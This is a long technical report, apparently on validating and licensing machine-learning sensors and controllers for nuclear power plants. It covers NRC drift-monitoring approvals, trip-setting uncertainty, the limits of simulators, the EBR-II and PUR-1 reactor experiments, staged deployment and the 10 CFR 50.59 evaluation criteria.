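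The NRC review mentions a modified distance that ignores any reading outside its stored range. This prevents one out-of-range reading from distorting the comparison for the other signals, but the estimate for that signal still stays within the stored range.

A neural network can make a similar mistake, even though it isn't confined to the range of its training data. In normal operation, high feedwater flow means plenty of water is reaching the steam generator. If a pipe breaks between the flow meter and the steam generator, the meter may read high while the steam generator empties. A network trained only on normal data will not have learned to lower its estimate of the level in this case.

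One partial remedy is to reject the estimate when the present state is unlike any stored one. In kernel regression, a very small sum of the weights indicates such a state. The sum was about 0.5 in the feedwater example, but a 25-point departure with *h* = 5 would reduce each weight to about 0.000004 or less. Rejecting the estimate is enough for an instrument check, which staff can suspend during a disturbance, but it doesn't help a protection system, which needs a correct value during the disturbance.

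### What the NRC has approved

Plants traditionally calibrate their safety instruments by hand at every refuelling outage. The NRC review puts the cost at $900 to $2,000 per instrument channel and cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the channels needed correction. In 1998 EPRI asked the NRC to allow longer intervals between calibrations for instruments that are continuously monitored. Staff would calibrate at least one instrument from each redundant group in every fuel cycle, and no instrument would go more than eight years without calibration. With 18-month cycles, calibrating one instrument per cycle would cover a group of four in six years.

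NRC staff found four weaknesses in monitoring. It checks an instrument only at the plant's current operating point, which is rarely near the trip setting. Its estimates are less accurate than a calibration reference, and nobody can trace them to a measurement standard. Technicians also lose a regular chance to inspect the equipment.

EPRI replied that monitoring should be judged as a whole, because it would find a drifting instrument during the cycle instead of at the end. In July 2000 the staff agreed that monitoring gave higher assurance overall than one calibration per refuelling outage. They accepted the general concept, subject to 14 requirements, but did not review or endorse either of the two algorithms EPRI had described.

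| Subject | What the plant owner must do |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Put a bound on every error in the estimate and allow for it; show with 95% probability and 95% confidence that drift stays within the value assumed in the trip setting |
| Range | Leave out instruments that always sit at one end of their range, unless the owner can justify including them; add an allowance for checking at only one operating point |
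| Algorithm | Distinguish a change in the plant from a drift in the instrument |
| Limits | Calculate the limits for "acceptable", "needs calibration" and "inoperable" consistently with the safety analysis; list the last in the technical specifications |
| Independence | Isolate the monitoring equipment from the safety instruments and preserve the plant's defence in depth |
| Quality | Verify and validate the software; control changes to it; test every function with known signals before first use and before each scheduled check |

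These requirements are a good starting point for any learned sensor, especially the one on range. A level instrument that reads near 50% all year provides little evidence about its accuracy at 20%, the scram setpoint.

US plants did not use the approval. Shumaker, in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, says that the industry found a few of the requirements too restrictive and expensive. He has an interest in this claim because he works for Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which sells a competing approach. By 2006, however, Électricité de France had regulatory approval and was using a form of averaging at all 54 of its nuclear stations, according to the NRC review.

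#### The 2021 approval

The NRC approved AMS's method in August 2021, as Shumaker (2023) records in *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters*. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) limits the method to transmitters that measure pressure, level or flow by sensing pressure or a pressure difference. The method averages the readings of a group of redundant transmitters and flags any transmitter that deviates too far from the average. It contains no learned model, so the approval is a precedent for this kind of monitoring programme but not for using a neural network in one.

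The main evidence came from the Sizewell B plant in Britain, which ran monitoring and manual calibration side by side. The two agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that manual calibration showed had not drifted significantly. In about 0.5%, monitoring missed a fault that manual calibration found.

That last figure is small partly because most transmitters had nothing wrong with them. If 5% to 10% needed adjustment, as studies at other plants suggest, monitoring missed between one in 10 and one in 20 of those. Some of the disagreements may have been errors in the manual work.

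Redundant sensors can also drift together. At Millstone 3 in 1987, oil slowly leaked from a group of pressure transmitters, and they all drifted in the same direction. Their average drifted too, so comparing each transmitter with the average would not have revealed the drift. A learned model that includes other kinds of signals, such as temperature and flow, has a better chance of detecting it because the pressure readings would gradually stop matching those signals.

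The draft evaluation deals with common drift by requiring a "backstop", a maximum time before staff calibrate at least one transmitter in the group. AMS says that British regulators accepted eight years for Sizewell B in 2006. The draft has four other conditions. The owner must:

- revise the plant's technical specifications
- attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show that another part of the circuit caused it
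- justify any drift limit that differs from AMS's method
- check whether an earlier decision to stop response-time tests still holds.

The last condition is needed because many plants justified dropping those tests by citing their regular calibrations. Drift monitoring has a limited ability to detect a slow transmitter. It can identify 31 of 35 known failure modes. The other four are a change in the viscosity of the fill oil, counted once for each of three transmitter types, and blocked holes in one type, which slow its response. AMS's method can compare the small, rapid fluctuations in each signal to look for a slow transmitter.

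In an undated statement, AMS says that six reactor units have received licence amendments to use the method.

### How instrument error enters a trip setting

The safety analysis assumes that protective action begins when the true value reaches an analytical limit. The instrument may read low, so the owner sets the trip earlier. For a high-pressure trip, one accepted method in the NRC review gives

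trip setting = analytical limit − (channel uncertainty + extra margin).

Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, because they rarely all have their worst values at once. A known bias is added in full. In a hypothetical pressure channel, calibration error is 9 psi, drift 12 psi, temperature effects 20 psi and bias 5 psi. The channel uncertainty is then

√(9² + 12² + 20²) + 5 = 30 psi.

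With an analytical limit of 2,410 psi and no extra margin, the trip setting is 2,380 psi.

A learned sensor that replaces this instrument brings its own error into the sum. One that only checks the instrument leaves the trip setting alone but uses up part of the drift allowance. If the allowance for calibration error and drift is √(9² + 12²) = 15 psi and the model's uncertainty is 9 psi, staff must declare the instrument inoperable when it differs from the estimate by

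√(15² − 9²) = 12 psi.

This leaves out the allowance for checking at one operating point, which would lower the figure further. A model uncertainty of 15 psi would leave no room for drift. Hines, Garvey and colleagues (2008), in the second volume of the same technical review, conclude that monitoring is useless for extending calibration intervals unless the model's uncertainty is known.

Infrequent checks also reduce the allowance. If staff check every three months in an 18-month cycle, they have to reserve three months' worth of drift for the time until the next check. That lowers both the 12 psi drift allowance and the limit for declaring the instrument inoperable to 10 psi.

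### A sensor that is accurate but slow

Response time matters because the plant keeps changing while the sensor catches up. If pressure rises at a steady rate and the reading lags by *T* seconds, then

error during the rise = rate of rise × *T*.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Coolant pressure starts at 2,250 psi and rises by 40 psi per second after a turbine trip. The safety analysis allows 0.5 seconds for the sensor's response and gives a peak of 2,690 psi, against an acceptance limit of 2,750 psi. The existing transmitter has a steady error of up to 30 psi and a lag of 0.5 seconds. The learned sensor averages the last 6 seconds of data, which reduces its steady error to 10 psi but makes it lag by 3 seconds in a steady rise.

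| | Existing transmitter | Learned sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest steady error | 30 psi | 10 psi |
| Further error from lag | 20 psi | 120 psi |
| True pressure when the reading reaches 2,380 psi | 2,430 psi | 2,510 psi |
| Delay after true pressure passes 2,410 psi | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Peak pressure | 2,690 psi | About 2,770 psi |

The last figure assumes that the pressure keeps rising at the same rate during the extra 2 seconds. The learned sensor is three times as accurate in steady operation, but with it the pressure rises through the 60 psi margin and exceeds the limit by 20 psi.

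Lowering the trip setting to about 2,307 psi would restore the margin, because the learned sensor would then trip as early as the existing transmitter does. But that setting is only 57 psi above normal pressure, down from 130 psi, so small disturbances would cause more unnecessary scrams.

Shortening the average to 1 second is a better solution, and it reduces the lag to 0.5 seconds. If the steady error came entirely from random noise, it would grow by a factor of √6, to about 24 psi, which is still below the transmitter's 30 psi. The learned sensor would then pass but lose most of its advantage in accuracy.

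An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal a delay in the sensor's response, because a 10-second transient contributes only ten values to a year of readings taken every second. The tester should feed the sensor the fastest change in each Chapter 15 event whose analysis relies on it and measure the delay at the trip setting. The measured delay has to include data collection and computing time, because a model that runs once every 2 seconds can add up to 2 seconds by itself.

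### Shared training data

Plant owners often rely on two different sensors so that one fault can't disable both, but two learned sensors that look different may still share a fault. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem for cameras that read analogue gauges and cameras that watch for fires in nuclear plants. The report, written for the Light Water Reactor Sustainability program, a US government research effort to keep existing plants running, compares the technology with the safety requirements for digital control equipment.

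Developers of image models often train them on the same public collections of pictures, and it isn't always possible to find out how much two collections overlap. Two suppliers could therefore sell models with different designs that learned the same mistake from the same pictures. Al Rashdan and colleagues conclude that the models' independence is questionable, which leaves the plant open to a common-cause failure.

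Even a small overlap matters. Suppose each of two gauge readers is wrong on 1% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one image in 10,000. If a tenth of each reader's errors come from shared training pictures and occur on the same images, both are wrong on about

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

of images, or 11 times as many.

The overlap can also inflate test results, just as splitting one plant event between training and testing does. Suppose half the test pictures are copies of training pictures, and the model reads all of those correctly but only 90% of the new ones. It will score 95%, and the owner will believe the error rate is 5% when it is 10% on new pictures. An owner who buys a model from someone else may not know which pictures it was trained on.

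The same reasoning applies to sensors that learn from plant records. If two suppliers train models on the same years of data, and deposits made the feedwater meter read 2% high throughout, both models will learn the error. Their agreement will then look like evidence that both are accurate. Two models trained on runs of the same simulator will likewise share its errors.

An owner can test a learned sensor fairly with data recorded after the developers froze the model, such as new photographs of the plant's own gauges. Diversity between sensors is harder to establish. Training them on separate records helps, but it is best to pair a learned estimate of feedwater flow with an instrument that works on a different physical principle, such as an ultrasonic flow meter, whose readings neither supplier used for training.

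## From simulator evidence to plant evidence

Engineers can test a learned sensor on plant readings collected after training, but they won't deliberately cause an accident, such as a steam pipe break, to test a learned controller. Most of the evidence about off-normal states therefore comes from simulators, and the owner has to show how much of it applies to the plant.

### How a simulator differs from a plant

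| Difference | Example | Possible effect on a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Physics error | Steam bubbles collapse more slowly in the simulator than in the plant | The controller adds cold water too fast |
| Noise | The level reading flickers by half a point | The valve moves every second |
| Delay | Readings arrive late | The controller corrects an error that has already gone, and overshoots |
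| Actuator wear | A worn valve sticks, then jumps | The command keeps rising until the valve jumps too far |
| Ageing | Deposits reduce heat transfer | Normal readings drift away from the training data |
| Operator action | An operator takes manual control of one feedwater valve | The level moves in ways that the controller's own commands do not explain |

Some physics errors come from what a simulator leaves out. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to load-following using point kinetics, equations that treat the whole core as a single point. Power cannot drift towards the top or bottom of the core in this model, so a controller trained on it learns nothing about the axial offset that the Framatome networks had to control.

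Other errors appear when engineers replace a slow physics program with a fast learned copy. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a live computer model of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. One of the model's networks predicts how neutrons are distributed through the core. Its predictions differed on average by 3.62% from those of the physics program it copies, but by 17.81% from gold-foil measurements. The two figures cover different places, since the foils sat at the edge of the core, where the network tends to do worst. The physics program itself differed from the foil measurements by 6.75%. An owner who saw only the comparison with the program would greatly overestimate the network's accuracy.

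#### Delay

Delay can make a good controller unstable. In the reactor example used earlier for reachability analysis, the network's command *u* = −0.5*x* quickly brought power back to its target. If the network receives readings that are three steps old, the equation becomes

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*x*ₜ − 0.5*x*ₜ₋₃.

Suppose power has been 4 points above the target for some time when the controller takes over. Power passes the target at the second step and is 4.6 points below it by the fifth. It then swings back and forth, a little further each time, and crosses the 5-point limit at step 23. With a delay of two steps, the swings die out.

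This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which covered reading errors of up to 6 points, because after three steps the old reading is off by 6.5 points.

#### Noise and wear

Simulated noise may not match the noise on real hardware. *Advanced Controls for Advanced Reactors* (2025) compares a conventional controller in simulation and on hardware. The overshoot was larger on the hardware in one case and smaller in another, so no single correction factor would have made the simulation match. The steady errors were larger on the hardware, possibly because of noise.

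Learned controllers can react to noise by moving their actuators constantly. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, the motor commands of a conventionally trained network oscillated at about 330 Hz on a real drone. A different training method reduced this to about 130 Hz, with much smaller swings. A feedwater valve could not follow commands that fast, but a valve that reversed every second would move over 31 million times a year and wear out early.

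### Why plants record few accidents

If a plant has one ten-minute disturbance in a year, only about one in 50,000 of that year's readings comes from the disturbance. Chatzidakis (2026), the associate director of PUR-1, notes that the amount of abnormal data can limit how well a learned anomaly detector performs.

The protection system also cuts the most useful records short. After a scram, we can't tell from the record what would have happened if the reactor had stayed at power. The protection system should work this way, but this leaves the simulator unchecked against plant data in the states where a bad controller would take the plant.

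Normal operating data are plentiful, but feedback control limits what a model can learn from them. The existing controller opens the feedwater valve whenever the water level falls, so the records almost never show the level falling while the valve stays still. A model fitted to these records may not be able to separate the valve's effect from that of whatever made the level fall.

Engineers can get around this by deliberately disturbing the plant. On the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, an Oak Ridge reactor of the 1960s, Kerlin and Ball changed the reactivity in steps, in pulses and in a pattern that looked random, and measured how power responded. The results generally agreed with predictions. A power plant's owner can run similar tests by making small changes to a setpoint, but can't test anything resembling an accident this way.

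### How engineers validate a system code

Since plants can't supply the accident data, engineers check system codes mainly against experiments. The NRC describes an acceptable four-part process in Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005).

1. The applicant defines the purpose of the calculation: which events, which type of plant, and which results matter, such as peak cladding temperature. Specialists then rank the physical processes by how strongly they affect those results.
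2. The applicant collects experiments that cover the important processes, works out how well each represents a full-size plant, and states the measurement errors.
3. The applicant builds the calculation, usually from one or more existing codes.
4. The applicant compares the individual formulas with small experiments and the complete calculation with tests on whole systems, and then states the remaining bias and uncertainty.

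A code is therefore validated only for a particular purpose. Specialists who rank processes for a large pipe break have little reason to rank valve friction or the lag of a level instrument highly, but both could be decisive for a feedwater controller. An owner who wants to use the same code to test such a controller has to return to the first step.

#### Scaled test facilities

Experimenters cannot afford to build a full-size plant for each test, so they build smaller copies. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, for example, reproduces a pressurised water reactor at full height but 1/48 of the volume, with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The full height preserves the forces that drive natural circulation.

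If a vessel is scaled down to 1/48 of its volume at full height, its diameter shrinks by a factor of √48, or about 7. Each litre of water then touches about seven times as much wall, so the walls store and lose too much heat. Engineers have to correct for such distortions before they apply the results to a plant.

The facility's heaters also supply at most 10 MW, about 14% of a reactor's full power at this scale. That is enough to study a loss of coolant after a scram, when the fuel gives off only a small share of its normal heat. But a learned controller acts mostly before a scram, and good agreement with these experiments is weak evidence that the code is accurate under those conditions.

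Instrument errors set another limit. The rig described by Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, has three water loops and 15.7 kW of electric heating. Its flow meters are accurate to 5% and the thermocouples in its fluid to 1 °C. At full heating and about half the maximum flow, the water warms by about 10 °C. An engineer who calculates the heat carried by the water from these readings gets an uncertainty of roughly

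√(5² + 14²) ≈ 15%,

where 14% is the combined error of two independent thermocouples divided by the 10 °C difference. A code could be wrong by 10% about this heat and still agree with the measurement.

### The EBR-II tests

Measurements of a real reactor in severe disturbances without a scram are much rarer, but Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a 62.5 MW sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, supplied them. On 3 April 1986, the operators switched off the main coolant pumps at full power, with the automatic scram for that event disabled. Later that day they returned the reactor to full power and cut off its heat removal instead. Both times the core heated up, expanded and lost more neutrons, and power fell without any control rod moving. Neither test damaged the fuel.

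The records continue past the point where an ordinary plant would have scrammed, so analysts can use them to check a code's prediction of how temperature and power affect each other throughout the event. The IAEA later organised a comparison in which teams from several countries simulated loss-of-flow tests at EBR-II and checked their results against the measurements.

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System (NAMAC), developed at North Carolina State University, builds on this work. It uses learned models to diagnose a disturbance, forecast the result of each possible action and recommend one to the operators. Its developers demonstrated it in a simulated loss of coolant flow at EBR-II. Within the conditions used for training, its recommendations kept the peak fuel temperature below the chosen limit.

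NAMAC has better support than a controller trained on a simulator that nobody has compared with a reactor. However, the EBR-II data can only validate the simulator. No learned controller was acting in 1986, so there is no measurement of how the reactor responds when one intervenes. The tests also provide little evidence about water-cooled plants, where boiling and high pressure matter and the core responds differently to heating.

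A digital twin is a computer model that stays synchronised with a physical system. Theos and colleagues list NAMAC among the academic digital twins and say that most such projects have had to use simulated or unsynchronised data because live plant data are often unavailable.

### Controllers that exploit the code's errors

An error that makes the result look worse is acceptable in a conservative accident calculation but can be dangerous in training, as the pressuriser spray example shows.

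For a turbine trip, analysts usually leave the spray off when they calculate the highest coolant pressure and turn it on when they calculate the smallest fuel margin. Suppose the code makes the spray cool the steam too quickly. This error doesn't affect the pressure calculation and makes the fuel margin calculation more pessimistic, so the code is suitable for both.

Suppose engineers use the code to train a controller for the spray. In the simulator, a late burst of spray always brings the pressure down in time, so the controller learns to wait, perhaps to reduce wear on the valve. In the plant, the spray works more slowly, so the pressure reaches the trip setting.

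Training tends to find such errors even when they are random. Suppose it compares 100 control strategies, all of which would give a true pressure peak of 2,300 psi. The simulator's error for each is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 psi. Training selects the strategy with the lowest simulated peak, which will be about 2,275 psi on average. The controller therefore looks about 25 psi better than it is, even though the simulator is right on average. The effect is weaker when similar strategies share much of their error, but stronger when training tries far more than 100 strategies, as it does in practice.

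If the engineer ran the selected strategy in a second simulator with independent errors, the expected result would be 2,300 psi. Chatzidakis (2025) planned a similar check for PUR-1. A control loop would forecast with a learned model while operating a physics model in place of the reactor, and then the two models would swap roles. This test is harder than the Framatome one, in which the optimiser forecast with the same equations that simulated the plant.

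In the *GURU* (2026) design, a fast, simplified physics model plans the movements of a control drum, and the controller may rely on it only within its certified range of conditions. Each command reaches the actuator only if it passes a check against a separate set of validated physics models, which stays in the loop permanently. The arrangement is sensible, but nuclear codes share many formulas, and if the planning and checking models share a faulty one for heat transfer, the check will not catch the resulting bad commands.

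### Subtracting the code's error from the limit

If engineers know how wrong the simulator tends to be, they can tighten the limit to allow for it. Suppose the learned spray controller has to keep the pressure below the high-pressure trip at 2,380 psi during a sudden loss of electrical load. In the simulator, the pressure peaks at 2,335 psi.

The engineer takes past load losses at the plant, simulates each one, and subtracts the simulated peak from the measured peak. The average difference is the bias, and the spread of the differences shows how unreliable a single prediction is. Then

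highest acceptable simulated peak = limit − bias − *k* × standard deviation.

The multiplier *k* comes from statistical tables. If the differences follow a normal distribution, it gives 95% confidence that the allowance covers 95% of future cases. It is larger when there are few records. In this example, the real peaks exceed the simulated ones by an average of 8 psi, with a standard deviation of 10 psi.

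| Past events compared | *k* | Highest acceptable simulated peak | Result for 2,335 psi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 2,330 psi | Fails by 5 psi |
| 10 | 2.91 | 2,343 psi | Passes by 8 psi |
| 20 | 2.40 | 2,348 psi | Passes by 13 psi |

The controller and simulator are the same in every row, but five more plant records change the result from a failure to a pass. An owner should therefore start saving detailed records of disturbances well before ordering a learned controller.

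The weakness of this method is that the old controller ran the plant in all those records. If the learned controller sprays later and harder, the simulator may have a different bias, and past events won't reveal it. The owner needs either an extra allowance or new data with the spray used that way.

The choice of limit also matters. When the limit is a peak reported in the FSAR and calculated with the same code, the code's bias affects both the limit and the new result, and may cancel when the two are compared. But if the spray was off in the FSAR calculation and is on in the new run, the error in the spray model affects only the new run and does not cancel.

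### Moving from the simulator to the plant

An owner can replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages.

| Stage | What is real | What is still missing | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The controller's electronics and software | The plant | Faults in timing, communication and computation, in any event that the simulator can represent |
| Running without authority | The plant and its instruments | The effect of the learned commands | How the controller responds to real signals |
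| Research reactor | A nuclear core, its detectors and a moving absorber | The steam plant, high pressure and most of the heat | Closed-loop control of a real chain reaction |
| Startup tests | The whole plant | Accidents | The response to mild disturbances |
| Limited authority at power | The whole plant in long-term service | Large commands from the learned controller | Performance and wear over months |

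The 1995 procedure for expert systems ranks measurements from plants and test facilities above results from other software. By that ranking, the evidence improves down the table, but it also covers a narrower range of events. The simulator can represent a broken steam pipe, which the later stages that use a real plant cannot.

#### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the engineer connects the real controller to a simulated plant through the same kinds of cables and signals it will use in service. The simulator has to respond to each command as it arrives, which was not required in the Advanced Test Reactor tests.

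Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) has worked towards this for very small reactors. Its predictive controller runs in a separate program and changes the reactivity of a simulated core and coolant loop. Running the controller on the final electronics instead would expose problems such as a calculation that occasionally takes too long.

A heated test rig has real water, pumps and sensors, which a simulator lacks. On the three-loop rig at Texas A&M University, a conventional industrial controller handles the safety interlocks, while higher-level programs, including the learned ones, make the complex decisions. The rig uses electric heaters, so unlike a reactor's, its power does not change by itself when the water warms up.

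#### Running without authority

In this stage, the learned controller receives live plant readings and computes commands, but the existing controller still operates the valves. Engineers compare the two sets of commands. The connection should allow data to flow only out of the plant's control system, so that a fault in the new equipment cannot affect the existing controller.

In an open-loop test at the plant, the learned controller's commands have no effect. The owner learns how the controller handles missing readings, real noise and maintenance work, and how often its monitor raises a false alarm. The test doesn't reveal errors that would build up through the plant if the commands took effect.

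Disagreements between the controllers can also be misleading. A learned controller that adds up its error over time can drift towards a fully open valve, like the idle backup described earlier. Engineers can reset it in the same way, or they can start a simulator from the plant's present state and let the learned controller run the simulated plant for the next 20 minutes.

The length of the trial limits what the owner can conclude from it. If the controller gives no bad command in a year, the owner can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about three bad commands a year. Serious disturbances are so rare that a year-long trial may not include one.

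#### The PUR-1 experiment

In July 2026, researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue reported controlling a real reactor with a reinforcement learning model. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment that linked computers in Idaho, the PUR-1 reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

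The team first used an automatic digital control loop to adjust the reactor's power from Idaho. They then added the reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics, to make the loop more autonomous. The task was to smooth out small fluctuations and hold power steady. Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments, and the reactor's safety system could override the remote commands throughout.

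The laboratory describes this as a first for a geographically distributed control system. Computer control of research reactors is much older than this use of reinforcement learning or control over this distance. In a Penn State teaching exercise, for instance, students designed an automatic power controller on a remote computer and ran it on the university's reactor.

Theos and colleagues describe in detail the equipment at PUR-1, the first US reactor licensed with fully digital instrumentation and control. The reactor's readings leave through a one-way link, so the outside computers can't send anything to its control system. Their commands go to separate equipment in the reactor pool, which moves an auxiliary rod filled with indium foil. A bad command can move only that rod, which has only a small effect on the number of neutrons, so the layout limits the command's effect physically, as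 an output limiter does electronically.

The team also met problems of the kind that separate a plant from a simulator:

- The ultrasonic sensor that measures the auxiliary rod's position picked up reflections from nearby objects. The team moved the sensor and averaged its readings.
- Encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average, which left 610 milliseconds of each one-second cycle for everything else.
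- Over two full cycles of raising and lowering power, the computer model's predictions differed from measured power by 9.2% on average. The team mainly blames errors in the measured strength of the control rods and errors passed from one model to the next.

A controller can hold power steady despite an error of 9.2%, because a new measurement corrects the forecast every second. The same error would matter much more in a runtime check like Framatome's, which simulates 30 minutes ahead.

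Neither the laboratory's announcement nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the number of runs, their length or how closely the learned controller kept power to its target. The paper by Theos and colleagues appeared a month later but does not report the July trial. The experiment shows that such a loop can control a real reactor at steady power, but it provides no failure rate, and there is no way to tell whether reinforcement learning did better than the ordinary digital loop that preceded it.

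Purdue has prepared for harder tests. Chatzidakis describes a system that forecasts the result of each permitted action, scores the forecasts, and excludes any action that would break a safety constraint. His slides include evaluations on load-following and falsified sensor signals. Results from such tests on the reactor itself, compared with the ordinary control loop, would be much more useful to a plant owner than another demonstration at constant power.

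#### Events that a low-power reactor cannot reproduce

PUR-1 produces about 10 kW of heat, roughly 1/300,000 of the output of a large power reactor. It sits in an open pool and has no coolant pumps, so most Chapter 15 events have no equivalent there.

| Event group | What PUR-1 can reproduce |
|---|---|
| Too much heat removal | Nothing comparable, because it has no feedwater or steam system |
| Too little heat removal | Nothing comparable, because it has no turbine or condenser to lose |
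| Loss of coolant flow | Nothing comparable, because water circulates naturally |
| Reactivity and power-distribution errors | Small unwanted rod movements, with almost no heating of the core |
| Gain of coolant | Nothing comparable, because there is no closed, pressurised coolant system to overfill |
| Loss of coolant | A leaking pool at most, without the sudden boiling that follows a loss of pressure |
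| Radioactive release | Fuel-handling accidents, in which a power controller plays no part |

Even for rod movements, PUR-1 bears only a limited resemblance to a power reactor. In one set of experiments there, the water near the pool's surface warmed by only about 1 °C in five hours. A controller can pass every test at PUR-1 without being exposed to the temperature feedback that dominates a power reactor's behavior.

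The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment shows how much this feedback changes the control problem. When Kerlin and Ball disturbed the reactor at 75 kW, its power oscillated with a 30-minute period and the swings died away slowly. At 7.5 MW, the period was two minutes and the swings died away quickly. The equipment was the same, so even a low-power test on the plant's own reactor does not show how a controller will behave at high power.

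#### Startup tests

The owner of a new plant raises it to full power in steps and tests it at each level. These tests, described in Chapter 14 of the FSAR, include changing setpoints, rejecting electrical load and tripping the turbine, so they provide closed-loop data from a real plant on a few anticipated operational occurrences. The owner of an existing plant could repeat some of them after installing a learned controller.

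There will never be many plant tests, because each one reduces generating time and stresses the equipment. If the controller passes three tests at each of four power levels, 12 in total, the owner can exclude only failure probabilities above 22%, and even that assumes the tests were a random sample of future conditions.

Startup tests are much more valuable as a check on the simulator. The engineer should predict each result, with its uncertainty, and file the prediction before the test. Suppose the engineer predicts that the steam generator level will fall to 41%, give or take 3 points, after a turbine trip at 50% power. If the measured minimum is 40%, the test supports thousands of simulated runs near those conditions. A minimum of 33% means the simulator is wrong, even if the controller avoided a scram and passed the test.

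The owner should finish the comparison at one power level before moving to the next, because an error found at 25% power is cheaper and safer to correct than the same error found at 100%.

#### Limited authority at power

In the last stage, the learned controller starts to affect the plant in normal service, but only slightly. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* suggests a convenient form for this. It leaves the plant's conventional controller in place and adds a learned signal during difficult changes in power. An owner could put a cap *a* on the learned part:

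valve command = conventional command + learned correction, with |learned correction| ≤ *a*.

If the cap *a* is 3% of the valve's range, the conventional controller can usually cancel a wrong correction by itself. The owner can raise the cap after a set period of good service, and lower it to zero at any time.

The conventional controller will also cancel a long-lasting correction, even if it is right. Its integral term accumulates the resulting change in level as error and gradually removes it, so the learned signal can help only while the plant is changing. That suits load-following, but it won't permanently improve the average level.

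A learned controller's good performance in service with a low cap on its corrections is weak evidence that it will perform well with a higher cap. With a 3% correction, the plant stays close to the states it visited under the old controller, where the learned controller has the most data and the simulator has the most support. A 10% correction can take the plant further from those states, so the owner should repeat the simulated scenarios and a selection of the startup tests before each increase in the cap.

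## Licensing a learned controller and changing it later

Before installing a learned controller or raising the cap on one already in service, a US plant owner must determine whether the change needs the NRC's approval. That depends on what the controller does and how its worst failure compares with the events in Chapter 15. The owner must repeat this determination whenever someone retrains the controller or replaces the equipment around it.

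### Changing a plant without prior approval

Under 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an owner may change the plant described in the final safety analysis report without a licence amendment only if the technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria.

NRC staff estimated in 2015 that the owner of each reactor unit screens about 475 proposals a year under this rule, and that about five go on to a full evaluation. A learned feedwater controller would almost certainly need a full evaluation, because it changes how the plant controls a function that the FSAR describes. The table applies the criteria to the earlier example, in which one network replaces the separate controllers for three feedwater valves.

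| The owner needs an amendment if the change would | Learned feedwater controller |
|---|---|
| 1. Make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent | Hard to rule out, because a bad command can cause a loss or an excess of feedwater |
| 2. Make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely | Possible, if constant small movements wear out valves that the plant also needs in an accident |
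| 3. More than minimally increase the consequences of an analysed accident | Unlikely, if the controller makes no Chapter 15 event worse |
| 4. More than minimally increase the consequences of an analysed malfunction | Unlikely, on the same condition |
| 5. Create the possibility of a different type of accident | Probably not for feedwater alone; more likely if the network also moves control rods |
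| 6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | Yes, if all three valves can open at once and the FSAR covers only one |
| 7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release | No, if fuel and pressure stay within their limits |
| 8. Depart from the FSAR's method of evaluation | Yes, if the owner analyses a new event with a code that the NRC has not approved for it |

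The first criterion is difficult to settle by testing. Engineers usually count the milder Chapter 15 events as accidents here, and the rule gives no figure for "more than minimal". Suppose the old controllers caused a loss of feedwater once in 20 years, and the owner treats an increase of up to 10% as minimal. The new rate must then stay below 0.055 a year. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes

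3 ÷ 0.055 ≈ 55 years

of simulated operation without a loss of feedwater. A learned controller exactly as reliable as the old ones would get through those 55 years only about 6% of the time. Most owners would therefore have to argue from the design, for example that a limiter keeps feedwater above half of the steam flow whatever the network commands.

The sixth criterion is the most likely to require an amendment. A draft that NRC staff discussed at a public meeting in September 2019 calls it especially important for digital equipment, because one software fault can disable several components together, producing a result that the FSAR doesn't contain. Limiting the network's outputs, as described earlier, may avoid this. The other remedy is to add "all feedwater valves open" to Chapter 15, but the owner would almost certainly need an amendment because that result is new.

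If the change meets none of the criteria, the owner writes down the reasons, installs the controller, and includes a summary in a report it must send the NRC at least every two years. Otherwise the owner applies for an amendment and waits for approval. In either case, an owner would be wise to talk to the NRC about the first learned controller at a plant. Dennis (2025), an NRC data scientist, writes in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that without guidance both applicant and reviewer find it hard to judge whether an application is complete, and that early meetings and draft reports have helped.

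The rule also covers tests and experiments. A learned controller that receives data but issues no commands should raise few difficulties, but a trial at power needs its own evaluation even if the controller's authority is tightly capped.

### The route for a protection function

An owner who wants a learned model to trip the reactor is very unlikely to avoid a license amendment. The technical specifications contain the trip settings and the tests that staff must perform on each channel, and a learned function would almost certainly change some of them. Changing the specifications requires NRC approval, even if the modification itself meets none of the eight criteria.

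*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* explains that the US framework does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, but that any AI must run on a digital platform, which must meet existing instrumentation and control requirements. Reviewers would therefore start with the standards for independence and common-cause failures that they apply to conventional digital protection equipment.

A supplier of a learned trip function could first seek a general approval, as Analysis and Measurement Services did for its drift monitoring method, and leave each plant to apply for its own license amendment. The general approval could not cover anything that depends on the plant, including the probability of failure.

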